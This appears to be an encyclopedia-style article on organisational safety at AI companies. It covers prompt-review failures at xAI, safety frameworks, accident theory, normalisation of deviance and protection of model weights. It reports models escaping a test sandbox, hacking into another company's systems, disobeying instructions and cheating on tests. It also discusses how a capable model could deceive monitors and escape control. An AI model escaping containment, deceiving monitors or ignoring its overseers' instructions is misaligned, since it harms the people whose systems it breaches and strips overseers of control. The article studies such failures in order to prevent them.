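# Organisational safety at AI companies

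## What organisational safety covers

Organisational safety is what an AI company does as an institution to keep its work from causing harm. It includes the company's security and internal rules, who may approve or stop a piece of work, the channels through which staff report problems, and the habits that affect whether staff use those channels. Model safety is research and engineering on how an AI model behaves, including alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended), robustness against manipulation, and refusal of harmful requests. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. In a May 2025 failure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the model appears to have roughly followed its instructions.

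### The Grok prompt change

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes another who had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reporters got similar answers from several accounts, according to CNBC Africa. The next evening, xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation to tell a model how to respond. According to the company, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies. xAI did not publish the altered wording or name the person responsible.

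The company already required changes to the prompt to go through code review, in which a colleague normally inspects an edit before it takes effect. In the statement, which IT-Online quoted at length and on which this whole account rests, xAI admitted that whoever made the edit had circumvented the review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could inspect each change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

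It was also the second such episode in three months. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Grok briefly refused to draw on sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for pushing through an unapproved prompt change. If both explanations are right, xAI had three months' warning that its staff could bypass the review.

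Developers steer a model through its system prompt, so a model that disregarded the prompt at will might have ignored this instruction but would be harder to control in other respects. The weak point was the permission to edit the prompt. Security specialists would classify the case under insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or alters a system.

xAI did publish the prompts, and on this measure it moved ahead of larger rivals: Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no such disclosure by OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their frontier systems. The promise held up less well in practice. In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic material, and xAI traced the failure to an update in code upstream of the bot, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. The programmer Simon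 Willison noticed that a line of prompt text which xAI blamed for the behaviour did not appear anywhere in the published history. He put the gap down to the company's habit of updating the public copy by hand.

### Why neither kind of safety implies the other

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse every request for help with a weapon, and a thief copies its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The thief can run the copy without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. The original model's good behaviour does not prevent misuse of the copy. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the non-profit, which evaluates AI models, similarly argues that testing a model before release does little to prevent theft.

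A company can also handle an unsafe model safely. Companies routinely keep what researchers call "helpful-only" models, versions without the training or filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. These models do poorly by the standards of model safety, since they will try to assist with almost anything, but researchers need them to find out how much harm a model could do if someone stripped its safeguards away. The public may come to no harm as long as the company confines the model, limits who can use it and never releases it. However, an employee with bad intentions would find a helpful-only model unusually useful.

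### From training to release

A frontier company (one that trains AI models at or near the most capable level) takes a model through training, testing, internal deployment and release, and has to make a different decision at each stage.

In training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well. Later rounds often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The company decides whether to start a run and, as results come in, whether to continue it. METR explains that this decision is harder to reverse than later ones, because a company can end the risks of customers or staff using a model by withdrawing it, but once the weights exist somebody may steal them, even if all further training stops. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety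 documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on models it meant to deploy.

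Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for signs that a model acts against instructions. Many models now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as code execution or web access. Because an agent can take actions during a test, testers run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to stop a model from reaching anything outside it. The company must decide how strong the sandbox has to be and whether the results justify giving the model to staff.

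A weak sandbox can turn a test into an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent testing failures at frontier companies came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. If that is right, even an incident that looks like a model out of control is largely an organisational failure. But organisational failures can't be cleanly separated from problems with the model. A sound sandbox would have contained the OpenAI models, but their attempt to cheat on the test would still need explaining.

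Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before any public release and sometimes without one. The company decides which employees may use the model, what the model may access, and who monitors it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between sandboxed research and external deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, the risk rises at this stage because staff can connect the model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Unreleased models may also be a company's most capable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some are far more capable than anything on sale and that staff at Anthropic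 and OpenAI doubt whether they can be released safely.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, and that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it withdrew the model when no law required it to, but the public learned of the problem only when the company chose to disclose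 it.

At release, the company decides whether to offer the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. It may begin with a few trusted customers or leave some functions out of the consumer version. Safety decisions continue after release. The Grok episode resulted from an edit made without the review xAI required, when the model was already in public use.

### Safety frameworks and the five working parts

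Companies now have written policies for most of these decisions. A safety framework is a company's published document linking levels of model capability or risk to the safeguards it must have in place. xAI's framework (2026), in effect since 30 June, is a typical example. It covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each, xAI commits to estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be and judging, with a margin of safety, whether the risk is acceptable. Public release depends on that judgement. A full assessment takes place at least once a year, and a serious incident or the release of an updated model may trigger a smaller one. The framework also provides for encryption of the weights, limits on access to them, a yearly review of which attackers the company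 should be able to withstand (insiders included), and named "risk owners" who watch for critical incidents.

Under its framework, xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk, and "may" carry out a post-mortem after an incident. Readers cannot tell from this wording whether the company would do either. The framework also lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards, as high-priority instructions that enforce its refusal policy. Anyone who can change the prompt unnoticed can therefore disable part of the safety system, so the framework is no more reliable than the review process that failed in May 2025.

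Some frameworks are voluntary, while others are written to meet legal requirements. OpenAI has both kinds. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act. The two can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the second depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

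Putting a framework into practice takes five parts. Security keeps outsiders and insiders from stealing or altering weights, code and prompts, and specialists grade it by the strongest attacker a company could resist. Containment keeps a model inside its sandbox during training or testing. Oversight of internal use covers what staff do with powerful models and what agents do on their behalf. Authority to stop defines who can halt a training run or a release, on what evidence, and over whose objections. Reporting and outside checks make sure that managers and directors hear about problems and that people outside the company can test its claims. A gap in one part can make the others ineffective. For example, an order to stop comes too late if the engineer who saw the problem had nobody to tell.

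### An early list of good practice

In spring 2023, before most companies had a safety framework, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed experts on which practices they would endorse. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports the results. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, where AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average rating across all statements was 1.39.

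Seven practices won the agreement of 98% of those who rated them:

- assessing risks before deployment
- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning third-party audits of models
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults
- restricting how people can use a model after release
- monitoring deployed systems and their uses
- reviewing research for potential harm before publishing it

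Almost all of these are about the model or its release. Practices about the company's own conduct did somewhat worse on the whole, as a selection grouped by the five working parts shows.

| Working part | Practice in the survey by Schuett and colleagues | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect against espionage | 1.6 |
| Security | Require two people for critical decisions | 1.4 |
| Security | Track all copies of model weights | 1.3 |
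| Containment | Contain models with dangerous capabilities | 1.3 |
| Oversight of internal use | Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Authority to stop | Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Authority to stop | Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Reporting and outside checks | Report accidents and near misses | 1.7 |
| Reporting and outside checks | Set up an internal audit team | 1.3 |

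The two-person rule explicitly covered modifications to systems in production, the control that xAI needed two years later. The rule on internal deployment ranked 45th out of 50. Whistleblower protection was not on the list until a respondent suggested it.

The figures reflect the views of a small group of specialists. The researchers chose respondents for their expertise and availability, and acknowledged that the selection probably favoured experts they already knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and they agreed with the statements more strongly on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). Few respondents came from fields with long experience of hazardous technology, such as aviation or nuclear power. The statements were also abstract, and it is easy to agree that a company should contain a dangerous model when the statement does not specify how, by when or at what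 cost. Schuett and colleagues suspected that this wording increased agreement, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Several of the practices have since become ordinary. Red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, and in January 2025 METR described testing before release as the focus of many companies' safety policies. At OpenAI, outside assessment has gone further than a one-off audit. In November 2026 the company agreed to give four organisations deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

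The law has moved furthest on internal deployment, the practice that experts had rated near the bottom. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies must also review their safeguards before they deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. In California, the largest developers report on these risks to a state office, normally every three months, and the reports stay confidential. Illinois will require third-party audits from January 2028. As Transformer points out, these duties have little substance so far. None of the three states sets a minimum standard for safety practices, and the Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan without judging the plan's quality.

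Even these duties may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (December 2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin described a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, which would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

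## Why critics say safe models are not enough

The argument that an AI company needs more than safe models borrows from older work on industrial disasters. Sociologists and engineers who studied nuclear accidents and the loss of a space shuttle found that competent people could run familiar technology into catastrophe. Critics of AI companies expect the same to happen with models. In outline, they reason as follows:

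1. People working in organisations train, test and release AI models.
2. Organisations fail in ways that research on models does not address. Warnings get lost, deadlines crowd out checks, and staff get used to risks.
3. A company can therefore do good research on model safety and still cause a disaster.

Hardly anyone disputes that people at AI companies train and release the models, although companies now hand some of this work to AI agents. Most of the disagreement is about how organisations fail and whether AI companies are failing that way. The conclusion that safe models are not enough is modest, because it could be true even if disasters were rare and a company would prevent more harm by spending its next dollar on model research than on organisational safety.

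OpenAI once had a small accident of this kind. Its researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text, using a reward signal that scored good outputs higher than bad ones. During a code clean-up, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the run. A better training method would not have helped, because the model did learn what the reward favoured. A colleague reviewing the change or watching the run could have caught the error.

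In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark score for bias, robustness or alignment describes one component, while safety depends on how that component interacts with other software, the staff who run it and the incentives they work under. One of their examples is a badly formatted data update to a popular security program, which made a large fraction of the world's computers stop and restart, disrupting transport and financial markets. The argument does not depend on one view of how dangerous AI will become. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of AI itself as an existential threat, while others who stress organisational failure fear that it is one.

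### Normal accident theory

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and developed normal accident theory, set out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some technologies are both interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads to others before operators can work out what is happening. In such a system, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident. At Three Mile Island, one of the small faults was a maintenance tag covering lights that showed a valve was closed. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they happen rarely. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact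 with the rest.

Perrow's theory fits the accident record poorly, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners seldom crash. Mining and manufacturing ranked lower on his chart, but mines, refineries and chemical plants have often had worse records. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

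Leveson and colleagues criticised Perrow for treating coupling as a fixed property of an industry, when engineers can choose it. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers coupled it loosely. They divided the airspace into sectors with few points of contact, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

An AI company that gives a new model to every customer at once, or lets an agent change live systems with no delay, has coupled its work tightly. It can loosen the coupling by releasing the model in stages or making the agent wait for approval. This usually makes the work somewhat less efficient, so a company in a hurry may be reluctant to do it.

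### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations with good records. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power plants and electricity grids, and called them high-reliability organisations because they run hazardous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed the findings into five attributes. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich brought these to an AI audience (Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*):

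- Preoccupation with failure: staff study every known fault and near miss, and take a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: people with different training offer competing explanations of an anomaly, and reviewers try to prove each other wrong.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether the known inputs explain it.
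- Commitment to resilience: teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising.
- Under-specification of structures: decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, and anyone can halt operations. Other writers call this deference to expertise.

Dietterich argued that an AI system and the people around it must together be highly reliable, and that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation cannot achieve this. He compared two uses of face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of alerts were wrong. A police force might still use such a system safely if staff checked every alert. The same software could run on a body camera, but an officer facing somebody believed to be armed has no time to check. Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for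 overconfidence and complacency and to have the power to halt operations, which would require considerable trust in those systems.

Dietterich was mainly concerned with organisations that use AI. By 2023, researchers on catastrophic AI risk had extended the argument to companies that develop AI. They pointed out that AI developers, unlike nuclear engineers, have no well-tested theory of why their technology works. An AI system can also perform very well and still have a hidden flaw. For example, the program KataGo plays Go far better than people do, but researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. The researchers on catastrophic risk concluded that developers should expect accidents and concentrate on keeping them from growing into catastrophes.

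The same researchers used past disasters to argue that accidents can happen without competition. The Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl power station and the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that accidentally released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people. The space race had largely died down by the time NASA lost the *Challenger*. But pressure can exist without rivals, and staff at AI companies would still have deadlines if the companies stopped competing. NASA was behind on its launch schedule. At Chernobyl, according to Kroll and colleagues, a safety test was delayed into the night because nearby factories needed power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the resulting hazard.

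It is uncertain how well the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew would transfer to an AI company. Leveson and colleagues noted that most of the systems in the original research were loosely coupled, so their good records may owe as much to design as to culture. In a related paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) concluded that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

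Healthcare is a discouraging precedent for AI companies. *Safety III*, which criticises high-reliability practice among other approaches, describes only limited progress on preventable harm since a landmark report in 1999, outside a few targeted areas. One hospital group in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety events, but only after about eight years of management effort. Chip designers and makers of self-driving vehicles may be a closer match, since they also build something new under time pressure and their mistakes can have serious consequences. They often have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, to find as many important faults as possible.

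### Four mechanisms of drift

Perrow was concerned with technology that surprises its operators, but engineers had known for years about the fault that caused the *Challenger* disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch and called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, in which people breach a safety norm, no disaster follows, and the breach gradually comes to seem normal. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

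*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to frontier AI companies. It takes four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure and illustrates them with three disasters.

Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in below-freezing weather, because the O-rings that sealed its booster rockets might fail. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. According to Barkett and colleagues, NASA had once expected engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by this point anyone urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

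AI companies are under pressure from competitors and from the rivalry between the United States and China. It is harder to tell whether the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA. Barkett and colleagues assert that it has, but they rely mostly on general writing about AI races and do not examine the record of any particular release. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in summer 2026 is some evidence that managers sometimes halt work despite commercial pressure.

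The *Challenger* launch is also their example of false assurance from past success. Engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. Similarly, when a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, an AI company may conclude that the next, more capable model is safe too. Of the four mechanisms, this one probably applies best to AI, because it is an error of reasoning and has little to do with hardware. It may even be harder to avoid with AI, because researchers often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or a harmless quirk, whereas an engineer can remove an O-ring and measure the damage. However, a visible failure can shake people's confidence, as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 presumably did.

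Structural secrecy means that somebody in an organisation has information about a danger, but division of labour and layers of management keep it from the people who could act. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds, which they did not systematically report or analyse. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had no training for that combination of faults, and they acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

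The parallel with AI companies is looser here. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned in public and accused their employers of putting products first. But the leaders of those companies may have heard the researchers' concerns and disagreed. In that case the information got through, but the researchers lacked authority. Silicon Valley Bank may be a better comparison than a nuclear reactor. According to Kroll and colleagues, a stress test by the bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

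Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus model without designing a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737 and added software, known as MCAS, to compensate for the change in handling. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, was supposed to check the design, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' objections.

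Frontier AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, so the comparison with Boeing's self-certification is fair. "Erosion" fits their situation less well, because the FAA had decades of authority to lose, whereas regulators are only beginning to oversee frontier AI. Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois add limited oversight to a field that had very little.

Barkett and colleagues also claim that the mechanisms appeared one at a time in the historical cases but appear all together at AI companies. Their own account of *Challenger* contradicts this, because it describes two of the mechanisms in one launch. Their view that drift is common has better support. A review they cite covered 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found signs of drift in every sector. However, the review covered research that applied Vaughan's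 concept, so the researchers may have favoured places where drift was easy to find.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy has limits. AI developers employ large safety teams and publish warnings about their own technology, which makes them more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues argue that this awareness does not help much while the organisational structure stays the same, but they concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

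A more serious difficulty is that full evidence of drift normally emerges only after a disaster. Until then, a change such as a weakened pledge to pause could reflect either drift or learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart, but leave the test to future research. Companies that are learning should revise their frameworks after new safety findings, while companies that are drifting should revise them after competitive events such as a rival's release.

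### When safeguards fail together

Most AI companies aim for defence in depth, in which several layers of protection back one another up. Safety specialists often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the layers failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

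Real companies probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a company has four safeguards: a colleague who reviews code, a sandbox, a monitor who watches for odd behaviour, and a manager who must approve each release. If each fails independently one time in ten, a dangerous mistake gets past all four once in 10,000 times. Now suppose the company is under deadline pressure 5% of the time, and each safeguard then fails half the time because reviewers skim the code and managers approve releases without proper checks.

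| Conditions (hypothetical) | Share of the time | Chance that each safeguard fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deadline pressure | 5% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 16 |
| Overall | 100% | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 311 |

Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives an overall risk of (0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.0625) = 0.00322. That is about 32 times the original risk, and 97% of it comes from the 5% of the time when the company is rushed.

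An auditor who tested the safeguards one at a time could easily miss this. Each fails 12% of the time on average, only slightly worse than 10%. Multiplying the four rates gives a joint failure about once in 4,800 times, which understates the true risk by a factor of about 15. Adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind would roughly halve the risk, whereas it would cut the risk to a tenth if the safeguards failed independently. The company could do nearly as well by halving the time it spends under deadline pressure. These inputs are all invented, so the result doesn't estimate the risk at any real company, but it shows how a modest shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of several layers.

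In real accidents too, a single cause has disabled several safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft as it broke up. The break-up made two of the mechanisms ineffective and the fall disengaged another, which left one. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup O-ring, but the failure of the primary ring caused the backup to fail as well. Leveson and colleagues add that the backup had already made matters worse, because managers believed it would let the shuttle survive a cold launch even if the primary ring failed. Kroll and colleagues similarly object that the Swiss cheese model treats the holes in safeguards as random, when an organisation's structure often determines where they are.

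AI companies may create a new shared cause of failure by using models to check the work of other models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software pipelines in which similar models write the code, defend it and test it. Because the models share blind spots, the defender and the tester are likely to miss the flaws that the builder introduces. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models grow more capable, so better models would be better at checking without being more independent. It cites further evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

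### Disasters chosen because they happened

*Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX are well known because they ended badly. Many other organisations may cut corners for years without a catastrophe, and few people study them. The three case studies would read the same if a thousand organisations had drifted and only these three had disasters, so they cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept this and claim only that the cases show how the mechanisms work.

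Research on near misses avoids part of the problem because it does not start with disasters. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) proposed that managers count a near miss as a success and so feel safer, even when only luck prevented the harm. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), which covered hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs, sought to explain why some near misses breed complacency and others prompt people to act. The difference depends partly on how people interpret the near miss. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks, according to the abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

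Research on airlines is more hopeful. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of an industry with very few accidents. The researchers warned that an airline can mistake a close call for a success and become overconfident, but they found that airlines do learn from close calls. Complacency after a lucky escape therefore seems to be a common tendency that an organisation can work against. None of this research shows how often drifting organisations have disasters, and nobody has that figure for frontier AI companies.

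### Models that no organisation could control

Some people who worry about advanced AI think a focus on organisations misses the main danger. A sufficiently capable model with harmful aims of its own might escape any sandbox, deceive any monitor and persuade any manager. Good procedures would at best delay such a model, and the outcome would depend on whether researchers had aligned it.

This is a good reason not to rely on organisational safety alone, but a weaker reason for a company to neglect it, because somebody still has to decide whether to build the model. If no organisation could contain a misaligned model of that kind, a company that has not solved alignment can stay safe only by not training it, which requires managers who are able and willing to stop.

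Alignment research also needs an organisation to carry it out. One common plan is to proceed in steps: researchers use models weak enough to check to help them align slightly stronger ones, and ask before each step whether the next model is safe to run. The plan protects nobody unless the answer can be no, and unless the company will then wait, perhaps indefinitely. Even if the technical side works, a company may find this hard to do, for several reasons:

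- Careful work is slow and irritating, and employees who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules.
- The signs that it is time to pause may be subtle, and people are slow to notice evidence that would force them to abandon a major plan.
- A paused project leaves staff without work. They may fear for their jobs and press managers to resume.
- Researchers who disagree with a pause can leave and do the same work at a less cautious company.

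Those who make this argument want AI companies to make organisational reliability one of their top three priorities, because they think anything lower on the list gets dropped when time is short. The ranking is based more on experience of managing people than on measurement. But the obstacles are plausible, and alignment research would not remove them. Dung and Mai analyse seven alignment techniques and list unwillingness to pay a "safety tax", the performance or money a company must give up to make a system safe, as a way many different techniques could fail at once. A company might decide not to use a technique that works perfectly in the laboratory because it considers the technique too expensive.

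### Profit pressure and the case for law

Training a frontier model costs so much that only large technology companies and major investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. Some critics infer that a company which puts safety well ahead of profit will lose its funding to one that does not. They expect companies to abandon any internal safety arrangement that becomes costly. They cite OpenAI's non-profit board, which tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had to give way when Microsoft was ready to hire the company's staff. No outside body enforces a company's published safety framework, and the company can rewrite it. These critics would put their effort into legislation and treat AI companies' policy teams as ordinary corporate lobbyists.

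The objection is to the remedy and does not weaken the original argument, since profit pressure is one reason organisations fail. The high-reliability research also supports the objection. Nuclear plants and air traffic control are closely regulated, so some of their good habits may come from the regulator and not from a culture that an AI company could copy by itself.

The critics probably overstate how completely profit decides what companies do. After a serious accident, a company can lose customers, staff and investors, and face the regulators it hoped to avoid. A company that drops a public commitment looks untrustworthy and may face claims that it misled its shareholders. Many people at frontier companies also sincerely fear what they are building. It is hard to say how much these motives matter in a race. A company close to an important breakthrough might take more risks to get there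 first, or it might take fewer because an accident would lose it the lead.

Laws depend on people inside a company to make them work. A legislature can require a company to report incidents, but an employee must first notice the incident and tell somebody. The FAA had full legal authority over the 737 MAX, but its oversight failed because it depended on Boeing's staff for much of the checking. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to have safety staff who can delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want outside evaluators who do not rely on the developers for money or access.

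Law is the better tool against competitive pressure because legislators can set a minimum that rivals cannot undercut. But they cannot easily make a company willing to use a safeguard when doing so sets the company back. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something a company can install, like an operating system. In a good safety culture, they write, a junior pilot may overrule a senior one, but keeping to this under pressure depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

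## Protecting model weights and internal systems from theft and leaks

AI companies have a financial reason to invest in security, because they lose money when somebody steals their models. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and later ran the non-profit Palisade Research, thinks the profit motive alone won't make them secure enough. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he argued that companies had enough reason to keep out criminals, and some of them perhaps to keep out less capable states. He doubted that they would pay to withstand a leading state that badly wanted their models, because a company that did so would fall behind rivals that spent less on security.

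### What a thief gains

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who has copied the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, to run the model. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

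The thief also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, because these run on the developer's servers. The thief can then cheaply train away the model's refusals. Ladish's research group did this to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Ladish added that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to follow its developer's careful plans for running it.

A thief who steals training code or research secrets still needs data, skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power to produce a working model. But a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas a stolen model soon goes out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.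 A rival that had obtained the method before publication could have made any language model it trained much more useful. The report also states that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could in principle train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

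Research secrets are also harder to guard than model weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few servers, but a technique may fit into a few sentences, and staff need to discuss it to use it. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party.

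In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026). The public did not learn of the intrusion until 2024. An intruder can learn something valuable from staff messages without reaching the servers that hold the weights.

### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report graded defences by the strongest attacker they could resist. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

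| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of such an attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Few people with access, joint approval of sensitive actions, software that makes weights hard to copy |
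| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, no personal devices near the weights |
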